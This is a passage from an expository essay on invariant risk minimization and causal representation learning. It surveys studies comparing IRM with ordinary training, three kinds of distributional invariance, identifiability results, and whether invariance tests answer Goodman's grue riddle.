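Kamath and colleagues therefore reran the experiment with squared error and compared the whole range of random settings. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM at test. But when they chose the network that did best on the training objective, as a practitioner would have to, its test loss was notably worse than the loss from always predicting zero. They knew of no principled way to choose λ. So the result shows that a network can learn the stable feature from two environments, but not that someone without the test results could tell which of their networks had learned it.

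### Errors that cancel

A second set of numbers shows that the penalty can also fail for a deeper reason. Let the digit bit be wrong only 10% of the time everywhere, and let colour be wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% at test. The digit is now the better signal even in training, so this ought to be an easier problem. Kamath and colleagues compared ERM, true IRM and the linear form of IRM, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows and which allows a classifier only to rescale the feature. The losses were:

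| Environment | ERM | True IRM | Linear IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

True IRM predicts 0.8 times the digit bit, whatever the colour. Linear IRM predicts 0.956 when the digit and colour bits are both +1, but only 0.294 when the digit is +1 and the colour −1. ERM predicts 0.938 and 0.446 in the same two cases. Linear IRM's predictions therefore depend more on colour than ERM's do, although IRM was designed to remove that influence.

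Linear IRM accepts this predictor because its condition checks only whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would help. In the first training environment, the average of Y is 0.946 when both bits are +1 and 0.385 when they conflict in this way. Linear IRM's predictions are too high in the first case and too low in the second, and the errors cancel, so no common factor helps. In the second environment the averages are 0.929 and 0.5, and the errors cancel again. True IRM would reject this predictor because an output of 0.294 corresponds to an average of 0.385 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second.

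Adding training environments of the same kind does not help, because the sum of the two errors is linear in the reliability of colour. If the sum is zero at two levels of reliability, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues found that linear IRM chose the same predictor however many training environments they added in which colour was wrong less than 28% of the time. Raising λ made things worse, because it moved IRMv1 away from ERM and towards the linear solution.

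In real networks trained on coloured digits with these noise levels, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and selecting a model by the training objective gave one no better than always predicting zero. IRMv1's failure relative to ERM was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Limited data causes another difficulty. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which linear IRM does find the digit rule, then changed the error rates slightly, as random sampling would, from 25% in each to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. After that, no useful predictor was exactly invariant, and linear IRM returned the constant zero. A tolerance for small differences avoids this, but somebody has to choose the tolerance.

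These are faults in the algorithm, not in the underlying criterion. In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) proved that an exact solution of the original IRM problem has the lowest worst-case error over all environments under certain conditions, mainly that the training environments cover every value the stable inputs can take and that any feature invariant in training is invariant everywhere. They did not address whether IRMv1 finds an exact solution. The second condition assumes that training reveals every relevant change, so it leaves open the gap between training and target environments that the invariance argument already had. Theorems on how many environments are needed to close that gap bear on whether the test answers Goodman.

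Kamath and colleagues also found a modest weakness in the criterion itself, which is that a feature can have a stable relation to the target without being equally useful in every environment. In one of their constructions, two features each have a perfectly stable relation to the target. The first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of the second ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50 because its values are more informative in some environments than others. A learner whose training environments all favour the second feature will choose it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

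Later versions of IRM try to fix its penalty. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute the shortcomings of one such version to a lack of diversity among training environments and a penalty of fixed strength. They let the strength adjust during training and report results better than the earlier version's in most of their experiments. Such changes may improve the optimization, but they can't add variation that the training environments lack.

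### When ordinary training wins

Two of Arjovsky's co-authors, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, built a test suite called DomainBed so that researchers could compare methods for new environments on equal terms. In their 2021 results, with modern networks and the usual augmentation of the training images, ERM performed as well as the best specialized methods. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports later results with DomainBed's default settings on images in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs). Average accuracy was 60.6% for ERM and 58.0% for IRM, and nine other methods ranged from 59.3% to 62.5%.

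Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a reason to expect ERM to do well at labelling images. People label images by looking at them, and they do this in much the same way everywhere, so the relation between the whole image and its label is often already stable. If some rule also makes no errors in any environment, ERM can find it from enough varied data. Arjovsky and colleagues expected invariance to matter more when the label doesn't come from someone looking at the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

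Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, add that the penalties can do harm. A predictor that works everywhere must at least be optimal in the training environments, and its representation must keep all the information in the stable features. They argue that with only a few environments, a method that pushes hard for invariance may discard some of this information. They note that ensembles, which combine several trained models, have beaten ERM by a large margin, and they attribute this to ensembles keeping more of the information.

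Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the causal idea behind these methods on tabular data about people. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains (environments). For each task they selected the features that causally influence the target, then compared models trained on only those features with models trained on all features. The models with all features were more accurate in every task, both in the original domain and in the new one. In the first version of the paper, Nastl and Hardt also reported that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy between domains, and concluded that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features".

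The study also tested methods meant to find or exploit causes automatically. The causal learning methods did no better than standard models trained on the hand-picked causes. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than the hand-picked ones.

This is strong evidence against the advice to use only causes. It is weaker evidence against the advice to use stable features, because the causal features and the stable ones were often different in these data. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) re-examined the study and found that many non-causal features kept a stable relation to the target across domains, while the relation changed for several of the causal ones. A model that used all the features therefore benefited from stable features that the causal model lacked. Nastl and Hardt had not checked for stability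 before they sorted the features. If the non-causal features in a benchmark happen to be stable, a method for discarding unstable shortcuts has little to discard, and its score there doesn't show whether it would catch one. But Nastl and Hardt's study still counts against the assumption that causes are stable in practice, and much of the case for invariance rests on that assumption.

Invariance helped somewhat with the narrower job of finding causes. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) compared a rule-learning method with and without an invariance test on six data sets of the same kind, each with two environments and a list of known causes. Among the first ten features chosen, the version with the test included more known causes on four data sets and an equal number on one. It beat random choice on four data sets, while the version without the test did so on two.

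### Mild shifts and few examples

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM so often wins on realistic data. The training environments may not reveal which features are stable, and the stable features, even when known, may predict poorly. Their example has two causes of a disease, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. The target Y is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is Y plus noise of its own, all with variance 1. In a new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each shift upward by an amount t, apart from any change they inherit from other variables. X₄ has no such shift of its own. The average squared errors of the rules learned from the old population are as follows:

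| Variables used | Error in the new population | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2 | 3 | 11 |

Below a shift of about 1.22, the rule that uses every feature beats even the best invariant rule. A benchmark with mild shifts will therefore favour ERM even over a method that has identified the stable features perfectly, so losing to ERM on such a benchmark doesn't mean that the method chose the wrong features. The invariance criterion is less useful to anyone who cares about accuracy in one particular place and expects that place to resemble the training data.

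Suppose that the training data come from two populations that differ only in X₁. Every set of variables that includes X₁ passes the invariance test, and X₁ is the only variable that all these sets share. Invariant causal prediction therefore selects only X₁, and a rule based on it has the highest error in the table. IRM keeps all four variables, as ERM does, because their joint relation to Y was the same in both populations. Both methods computed correctly, but the data contain no sign that the first symptom will shift, and more cases from the same two populations would not provide one.

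Kostin and colleagues study how much a few labelled cases from the new population help a learner choose between candidate rules. If the errors of two rules differ by Δ, it takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases to tell which is better, and no method can do so reliably with fewer. Large shifts greatly increase the errors of the unstable rules, so fewer cases are needed. In simulations of the disease example, four labelled cases were too few at medium shifts, and eight brought the error much closer to that of the best invariant rule. At large shifts, four were enough.

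The invariance criterion did worse on Kostin and colleagues' gene data. They took ten highly active genes, chose one at random as the target and used four environments, one ordinary and three in which researchers had intervened on genes. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of predictors, which they attribute to many unmeasured variables that influence several genes at once. They had to consider all 512 possible sets and use labelled cases from the target environment to choose among them. The invariance test did not narrow the choice, and a better algorithm for the same test would not have changed that.

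### Text with known shortcuts

If the trouble with many benchmarks is that they contain no shortcut whose strength varies, IRM should do better where researchers add one. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Their texts were book reviews that readers had marked helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plot descriptions of thrillers and romances. In each collection, they created a shortcut in three ways: by inserting a word that usually matched the label, by making both the label and an inserted word depend on a hidden variable, and by keeping mostly texts in which a certain feature happened to agree with the label. In two of these designs, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. The remaining design also varied the shortcut's strength between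 the training environments and reversed it at test.

IRM beat ERM at test in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. For the book reviews with the inserted word, ERM's accuracy was 81.4% on data like the training data and 11.7% at test, while IRM's was 75.8% and 67.2%. IRM was always worse on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it ignored a clue that works there. When the shortcut was equally strong in both training environments, IRM did no better than ERM. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to start relying on the shortcut less, and larger differences generally helped more.

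They also used a correlation that exists outside the laboratory, between gender and profession in 397,000 short biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. They reversed the correlation at test. Average test accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM, but the improvement was uneven. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 91.7% for DJs and nurses, but only from 8.4% to 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals, which is still slightly below chance.

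The last experiment used a shortcut that carried some meaning of its own. The experimenters inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. ERM was right 87.0% of the time when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it conflicted. With a strong penalty, IRM was right 72.6% and 67.1% of the time, so the name mattered much less. But its accuracy fell to 71.6% on untouched reviews, against 75.9% for ERM, and to 70.4% overall at test, against 73.9%. A penalty a tenth as strong raised overall test accuracy slightly above ERM's, to 74.5%, but removed much less of the names' influence, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability.

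These results are good evidence that the penalty works when the environments expose the shortcut. They may not extend to current language models, because Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of a small, frozen language model. A larger model trained in full might find ways to satisfy the penalty without dropping the shortcut. The researchers also built the environments knowing what the shortcut was.

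Earlier work suggests that the benefit of IRM depends on how the environments are chosen. Dranker and colleagues (2021) applied IRM to natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It helped little when the environments were ordinary genres of text, but did better when they built the environments to differ in how common a known bias was. IRM likewise had no consistent advantage over ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. So far IRM has done best when someone already suspected a particular feature and collected data in which its strength varied.

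## Three kinds of invariance and the causal structures behind them

IRM and invariant causal prediction both require that, among cases with the same feature value, the target behaves the same way in every environment. But researchers also use "invariant" for features that meet at least two other conditions, and a feature can meet one of the three without meeting the others. Φ denotes the feature, Y the target and Pᵉ probabilities in environment e.

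- Marginal invariance: Pᵉ(Φ) is the same for every e. The feature takes each of its values equally often everywhere.
- Predictive invariance: Pᵉ(Y | Φ) is the same for every e. A given feature value indicates the target with the same probability everywhere. IRM's condition is the version of this for averages, and the two coincide when the target is yes-or-no.
- Class-conditional invariance: Pᵉ(Φ | Y) is the same for every e. Among cases with the same target value, the feature is distributed alike everywhere.

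Suppose that 90% of people with a disease have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. In one hospital half the patients have the disease, and in another a tenth do. The fever rate among patients with the disease is the same in both hospitals, and so is the rate among patients without it, so fever meets class-conditional invariance. But of 100 patients in the first hospital, 45 have the disease and a fever and 5 have only a fever, so a feverish patient has the disease with probability 0.9. In the second hospital the numbers are 9 and 9, so the probability is 0.5. Fever therefore fails predictive invariance. It also fails marginal invariance, because 50% of patients have a fever in the first hospital and 18% in the second.

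The cows and the wet hills from earlier sections complete the set. Each cell gives the probability in the first and second environment:

| Feature | Target | Feature | Target, given the feature | Feature, given the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green background | Cow | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| High ground | Rain | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.31 |
| Fever | Disease | 0.5, 0.18 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 |

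Each feature meets exactly one condition. The green background, the textbook spurious feature, meets marginal invariance because more cows and fewer camels stand on grass in the second country, and the two changes cancel out.

Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. If a yes-or-no target is more common in one environment than another, a feature that is informative but not conclusive can meet at most one of the three conditions. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given a fever are the hospital's overall odds of disease times 9, the ratio of the two fever rates. If the ratio stays fixed and the hospital's odds change, the odds given a fever must change too. The other two pairs of conditions also conflict. If the feature's frequency and its predictive value were both constant, the target's frequency would be constant. If fever were equally common in both hospitals and its rates among the ill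 and the well were also fixed, those two rates would have to be equal, so a fever would not be evidence of disease. Such a feature can meet all three conditions only when the target is equally common everywhere. Cows are equally common in the two countries, and the cow's outline meets all three.

### Causes, effects and where the environment acts

The three conditions suit different causal structures. In the altitude example, the probability of the effect given its cause stayed constant. The same is true in the fever example, because the hospitals differ in how many patients have the disease but not in what the disease does to the body. Predictive invariance is therefore the condition to look for when the feature causes the target, and class-conditional invariance when the target causes the feature. Machine-learning researchers call the second case anticausal prediction.

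A test that required predictive invariance would reject fever, but doctors are right to use it as long as they combine it with the local frequency of the disease. In a third hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. A rule fitted in the first hospital would have given 90%.

Marginal invariance fits a structure in which the environment affects the target without going through the feature. Suppose a gene raises the risk of a lung disease, and one of two towns has dirtier air. The gene is equally common in both towns, but people with and without it fall ill more often in the dirtier one. The gene is a cause of the disease, yet it fails the condition that is supposed to suit causes, because air pollution also affects the risk of disease and differs between the towns.

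So one has to know what the environments change as well as the direction of the causal arrow. If the second hospital has faulty thermometers, recorded fever among the ill changes too, and all three conditions can fail even though the disease still causes fevers.

In many prediction tasks, the features include both causes and effects of the target, such as a patient's risk factors and symptoms. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, model this case and try to keep only the causes. They call a representation "domain-invariant" if it meets predictive invariance in the environments observed so far, and "domain-general" if it meets it in every environment that the assumed causal graph could generate. They show that a representation containing only some of the causes can be domain-invariant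 and still fail later if an omitted cause shifts. Domain generality is defined only relative to a causal graph, because the graph determines which environments are possible.

### Learning the structure along with the feature

We usually don't know the causal graph. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, propose a method, SaCRL, that chooses among the three conditions while it learns the feature. The marginal condition holds exactly when the environment's label gives no information about the feature, the predictive condition when it gives none about the target once we know the feature, and the class-conditional condition when it gives none about the feature once we know the target. For each condition, the method computes a violation score, which is zero if the condition is fully satisfied. Training then minimizes the prediction error in the worst environments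 plus a penalty that depends mostly on the smallest of the three scores.

The weight of each score V in the penalty's gradient is proportional to exp(−βV), where β rises from 1 to 50 during training. If the scores were 0.02, 0.10 and 0.15, the weights would start out nearly equal, at about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. By the end of training, the condition with the lowest score would have 98% of the weight.

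Since a feature that ignores its input meets all three conditions, Behnam and Wang's central theorem concerns only features that predict nearly as well as possible. Among these, some feature meets the condition that belongs to the true structure exactly, and every feature violates the other two conditions by at least a fixed amount. The data can therefore reveal the structure, given these assumptions:

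- The data come from one of the three structures above, with the environment acting through hidden variables and not by rewiring the relation between feature and target.
- The environments differ in all three respects: in the distribution of the inputs, of the inputs given the target, and of the target given the inputs. If they don't differ in one of these, the matching condition holds trivially and nobody can test it.
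- The only independences in the data are those that the causal graph implies. This assumption, called faithfulness, rules out coincidences like the green background's constant frequency in the table.

On artificial data with a known causal structure, SaCRL identified the structure correctly in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 samples. In a test of the structure where the feature causes the target, its accuracy was 71.5% with two environments, 89% with three and 96.5% with four. On five problems built from published causal networks, it was correct in 75% to 95% of runs.

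The results on images are less convincing. In the coloured-digits task, where the relation between colour and label reverses at test, SaCRL's accuracy was 45.2%, which beat ERM (27.2%) and IRM (21.3%) but is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Behnam and Wang explain IRM's failure by saying that the label causes the colour, so IRM enforces the wrong condition. But the digit's shape has the same relation to the label in every environment, so it meets IRM's condition as well as the class-conditional one. CIRCE, which always enforces the condition they consider right, did worst, at 10.3%.

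They also trained on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. With photographs or cartoons held out, SaCRL chose the structure in which the feature causes the label. With paintings or sketches held out, it chose the reverse. But the direction of causation between a picture of a horse and the label "horse" surely doesn't depend on which pictures were held out. Their own test indicates that none of the three conditions held exactly in any of the four cases, and they describe the chosen structure as only the closest fit. SaCRL's average accuracy on three image benchmarks was still 2 to 4 points above the best competitor's. However, they set the strength of the penalty using test accuracy, and the advantage disappeared in the one case where they retrained the whole network (95.0% against 95.1% for ERM).

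If we replace environments with groups of people and use a risk score as the feature, the three conditions become the three main statistical criteria of fairness: equal distributions of scores, equal meaning of a given score, and equal error rates. Fairness researchers had already proved that these criteria are mutually incompatible except in special cases. Behnam and Wang say that data can show which criterion a good predictor can meet, but that choosing between the criteria is still a normative question.

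### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden variables that generated the observations and the causal relations among them, which is a larger aim than testing a given feature. For example, the pixels a camera records depend on a few hidden quantities, such as the positions of a lamp and a ball. The standard model is X = f(Z), where Z is the list of hidden variables, X is what we observe, and f is an unknown mixing function. Most work assumes that f is invertible, so that no two hidden states produce the same observation.

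Researchers say that the hidden variables are identified if every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data has the same variables, apart from harmless differences. Differences in the order of the variables and in their units, such as metres or feet, are nearly always harmless, and we can't determine either from the data. So "identified" usually means recovered up to relabelling and rescaling. Identification concerns what unlimited data would settle, so a real network trained on limited data may still fail to recover the variables.

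Without further help, even simple models are not identified. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

U = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and V = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2.

U and V are also independent and follow bell curves with variance 1. A model with U and V as its hidden variables and a mixing function adjusted to match produces the same observations. If Z₁ is the lamp and Z₂ is the ball, U and V are each a meaningless blend of the two.

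A second environment can distinguish Z₁ and Z₂ from U and V. Suppose the variance of Z₁ rises to 4 there while that of Z₂ stays at 1. U and V now each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so they are no longer independent. The only linear combinations that are independent in both environments are Z₁ and Z₂ themselves, reordered or rescaled. If both variances had risen to 4, U and V would have stayed independent, and the second environment would not have helped to distinguish the pairs.

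### Whether invariance does the identifying

Theorists had proved many such results separately, for interventions on hidden variables, paired photographs, time series, and several tasks that share inputs. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that most of these results rely on the same argument, which doesn't involve causation. In each setting, something about a block of hidden variables stays the same across observations. For example, two photographs of one scene share the exact position of the lamp, and an intervention on one hidden variable doesn't change the distribution of any variable that isn't downstream of it.

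Their main theorem has three premises. The learned representation keeps all the information about the block, it has the known invariance, and any function that also depended on a variable outside the block would break that invariance. The representation therefore captures the whole block and depends on nothing else. Yao and colleagues call such a block "block-identified". Its variables may still be mixed with one another. When each variable forms its own block, the theorem identifies single variables, up to relabelling and a smooth stretching of each scale. Yao and colleagues list 30 earlier identification results as special cases.

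They tested the idea with an operation that makes no causal sense, called a "nintervention". Three hidden variables form a chain, Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃. The nintervention gives Z₂ a new distribution unrelated to Z₁, while Z₃ still depends on the old value of Z₂. No experimenter could do this to a real system, since changing Z₂ would change Z₃, but Z₁ and Z₃ keep their distributions. A network penalized for failing to match those distributions recovered Z₁ and Z₃ well (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.86 and 0.87) and Z₂ hardly at all (0.07).

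This is good evidence for part of a bolder view, that identification comes from invariance and causal claims are an interpretation added afterwards. None of the theorem's premises is about causes, and the experiment, which was tiny and artificial, included no valid intervention. But the view goes too far in several ways.

Invariance alone is not enough to isolate a latent variable. Yao and colleagues give a counterexample to their theorem without its last premise. Suppose we know only that Z₁ is positive in both observations. Z₁ + Z₂ can also be positive in both, so a representation that outputs the sum can satisfy the invariance without isolating Z₁. The missing premise requires something to vary enough to rule out every such mixture, as the unequal variances did for U and V. Yao and colleagues show that for interventions, this premise matches the familiar assumption that the intervention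 changes the mechanism it targets. Some identification results fall outside the framework because they rely on how varied the distributions are or how sparse the connections are, with no shared invariance.

The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows which observations share an invariance. People usually know this from causal knowledge of how the data came about, even if that knowledge doesn't appear in the proof. For instance, they know that the two photographs show the same room before and after somebody moved the ball.

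The theorem recovers the variables but not the causal arrows between them. Yao and colleagues say explicitly that recovering the causal graph generally takes interventions or assumptions about the form of the mechanisms. The nintervention put Z₁ and Z₃ together in the invariant block, but if someone really changed Z₂, Z₃ would change with it and only Z₁ would stay the same. The invariance test is meant to tell us what will survive the next change, and for that we need the causal reading.

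The paper's practical example uses another kind of invariance, equal prediction error in every environment. The data are videos of ants in groups of three, and the aim is to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. Only some videos have human labels, and a network's mistakes can bias the estimate if they differ between treated and untreated ants. Penalizing differences in error between videos cut the average relative bias from 100% under ERM to 20% when the labelled videos covered only some of the experiments. A much stronger penalty made the results worse again.

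### How few environments are enough

Identification results are of little use if they require more environments than anyone can collect. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) recover the whole causal graph while assuming little. They allow any smooth, invertible mixing function and let each environment change several unspecified hidden mechanisms at once, though each hidden variable must be a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. But one of their assumptions alone requires 2n + m + 1 suitably different environments, where n is the number of hidden variables and m is the number of direct links in the network of dependences among them. For ten variables in a chain, that is 30.

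Some mixing also remains, because Ng and colleagues recover each variable only up to a mixture with its "surrounding parents", meaning its direct causes that also directly cause everything it directly causes. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, the last variable causes nothing, so Z₂ counts as its surrounding parent by default, and the method may return a mixture of Z₂ and Z₃ instead of Z₃ alone.

Two results from 2026 need far fewer environments. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove that the number of environments can grow with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. If each environment intervenes on only one variable, the number has to grow in proportion to the number of variables. Fewer are enough when each environment intervenes on many variables at once, chosen so that for any two variables, some environment intervenes on the first but not the second, and another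 on the second but not the first. Five environments are enough for ten variables, because there are ten ways to choose two environments from five, and each variable can be intervened on in a different pair. Thirteen are enough for 1,716 variables, since there are 1,716 ways to choose six from thirteen. The learner doesn't need to know which variables each environment intervened on.

In return, Lee and colleagues assume that both the mixing and the causal relations among the hidden variables are linear. They also need one undisturbed environment, interventions that cut their targets off from their causes, and a change in the noise that alters each variable's variance by a different factor, as in the example with Z₁ and Z₂. They then recover the graph, the variables and the intervention targets, up to relabelling and, for the variables, rescaling. They also prove, as most earlier work does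 not, that an estimator can recover all of these from a finite amount of data.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, need only three environments to find which variables cause which, however many variables there are and however nonlinear the relations. They compare a base environment with each of the other two and take the ratio of the comparisons. If a variable causes nothing else, the contribution of its mechanism cancels in the ratio, because the mechanism is the same in all three environments. The ratio then depends only on that variable's own noise, so it is independent of the variable's causes. If the variable does cause others, the ratio also contains noise from its effects. Checking which ratios are independent of which variables therefore reveals the direction of the causal arrows.

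Their problem is easier in one respect, because the causal variables are observed and only the noise is hidden. The result doesn't cover finding the lamp in the pixels. It also assumes that the relations contain no loops, that no hidden variable influences two observed ones, and that the noise of every variable shifts between environments, so two neighbouring regions that differ in one policy would not qualify. The empirical support comes from synthetic data. Most importantly, Montagna and Locatello assume that the mechanisms are invariant. If a mechanism changed between environments, the cancellation would fail and the inferred arrows could be wrong. So the low number of environments doesn't help anyone test whether a relation is invariant.

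Fever is "invariant" across the two hospitals in how often ill patients have it, but not in how likely a patient with a fever is to be ill. Anyone who calls a feature invariant therefore has to state the condition, and choosing the condition means taking a position on whether the feature causes the target or the target causes the feature. Similarly, before testing whether a feature that a language model computes from descriptions of cruelty is invariant across cultures, researchers have to decide which of three things should stay the same: how often the feature occurs, how people judge acts when it is present, or how often it is present when people judge an act wrong.

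## Whether the invariance test answers Goodman's riddle

Suppose a researcher has sensible variables, unlimited data from every training environment and an error-free algorithm, and knows which of the three conditions (marginal, predictive or class-conditional invariance) a feature ought to meet. The invariance test still can't distinguish "green" from "grue", and this can be proved in a few lines.

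### Features that agree on all the training data

Let Φ and Ψ be two features that take the same value on every input in the training environments but may differ on other inputs.

1. In each training environment, Φ and Ψ are equal with probability 1, so both have the same joint distribution with the target.
2. The three invariance conditions depend only on these joint distributions, and so does the error of the best rule based on a feature.
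3. Therefore Φ passes the test exactly when Ψ does, and neither has a lower error than the other.

Suppose a machine that sorts gemstones has learned to pick out emeralds by their colour. Its training environments are mines in Colombia and Zambia over several decades, all before Goodman's time t. In all of them, the grue stones are the green stones. If greenness indicates an emerald equally well in every mine and decade, so does grueness, yet a machine that relies on grueness will start to label sapphires as emeralds after t. Adding more mines and decades from before t would not help. The problem also extends beyond "grue", because changing the values of any feature that passes the invariance test, on inputs that no training environment contains, produces another feature that passes.

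The same difficulty arises one level up, because "this relation is invariant" is itself a generalization, with environments as its instances. If colour has indicated emeralds equally well in ten decades, that evidence fits equally well the hypotheses that it does so in every decade and that it does so only until t. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that if Newton's apple and the planets obey the same equations, then gravitation is probably real. This is a good inference, and the variety of the cases makes it persuasive. But it generalizes from observed settings to all the others, so Goodman's question still applies, as when he asked why evidence about iron should bear on copper.

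Arjovsky and colleagues define their target environments in a way that excludes the kind of change a grue-like hypothesis describes, in which the target's link to its causes is different after t. The set is very large, and they mention an environment in which someone has switched off the Sun. But they admit only "valid" interventions, which leave the average value of the target, given its direct causes, unchanged. They also require that the causal graph has no loops and that the noise in the target stays within a finite range. Under these conditions, they state that a predictor is invariant across the whole set if and only if it uses just the direct causes of the target. They restrict the interventions because prediction would be impossible if anything at all could happen to the target's link to its causes. That is fair, but Goodman wanted to know why we may assume that the link stays the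 same in one vocabulary and not in another.

### Environments that change course

A milder assumption about how environments vary might replace this stipulation. Kamath and colleagues consider a continuous family of environments, indexed by a number θ between 0 and 1 that might stand for a date or a latitude. Each value of θ has its own probability distribution. If a relation is constant over part of the range of θ, is it constant over the rest?

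They show that continuity alone does not guarantee it. Their counterexample uses the two-bit problem, with its digit bit and colour bit. Up to θ = 0.25 the digit is wrong 10% of the time, while the colour's error rate rises steadily from 0 to 30%. After that the colour's error rate stays at 30% and the digit's begins to climb. Neither rate ever jumps. The last column of the table gives the loss (half the squared error) of the best digit rule from the training range, which predicts 0.8 times the digit bit:

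| Setting θ | Digit wrong | Colour wrong | Average label when the digit bit is +1 | Loss of the digit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 12% | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 24% | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 88% | 30% | −0.76 | 1.43 |

A researcher with perfect data from every setting below 0.25 would have uncountably many training environments. The digit would pass the test in all of them, yet at θ = 0.9 the digit rule would still do far worse than always predicting zero, which has a loss of 0.5. Unlike the failure in the proof, this one comes from a change in the relation between the digit and the label, not from new inputs, since every combination of the two bits already occurs in training.

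Kamath and colleagues also have a positive result for analytic families. A function is analytic if, around each point, a power series (a sum of the form a₀ + a₁θ + a₂θ² + …) gives its exact values. Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are analytic. If two analytic functions agree on any interval of the dial, however short, they agree on the whole dial. So if the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ, a relation that is constant on some interval is constant everywhere.

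When there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, two settings chosen at random are enough for the exact version of IRM, except for coincidences of probability zero. The average label for any group of inputs is a ratio of two analytic functions of the setting. If that ratio varies, two random settings will almost never give the same value, and there are only finitely many groups of inputs to consider. The linear form of IRM, which its practical version approximates, needs a larger set of settings, such as a whole interval. With infinitely many possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues prove the result only for such larger sets.

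Being analytic is a much stronger condition than being smooth in the everyday sense. Suppose the digit's error rate is exactly 10% up to θ = 0.25, and beyond that is 0.1 + exp(−1/(θ − 0.25)). This curve has no kink, and all its derivatives are zero at 0.25. At θ = 0.3 the error rate is above 10% by about two parts in a billion, at 0.5 by 1.8 percentage points, and near the end of the dial by about 26. Below 0.25 the curve is identical to one that stays at 10%. Assuming that a family is analytic means assuming that whatever will happen outside the observed range has already left a trace inside it. This is plausible for the temperature of a cooling metal, but false for a law that takes effect on a certain day or a hospital that replaces its scanners.

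The assumption also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the dial is the time at which someone first examines an emerald. If all emeralds are green, the probability of "green" is 1 at every setting, and a constant function is analytic. If all emeralds are grue, the probability of "green" drops from 1 to 0 at t. But for someone who records stones as "grue" or "bleen", the probability of "grue" is constant if all emeralds are grue and drops from 1 to 0 at t if all emeralds are green. The theorem applies to whatever labels are in the data, so a speaker of the grue language who assumes an analytic family will validly deduce that later emeralds will be grue. The assumption therefore favours "green" only for people who already describe stones as we do.

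### How many environments the test needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) examines how many training environments IRM needs to find a stable rule, if one exists. In the paper's model, the label is +1 or −1. Some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental, have averages that differ between environments. The learner receives a mixture of all of them, as a camera mixes the shape of a cow and the colour of the grass into pixels.

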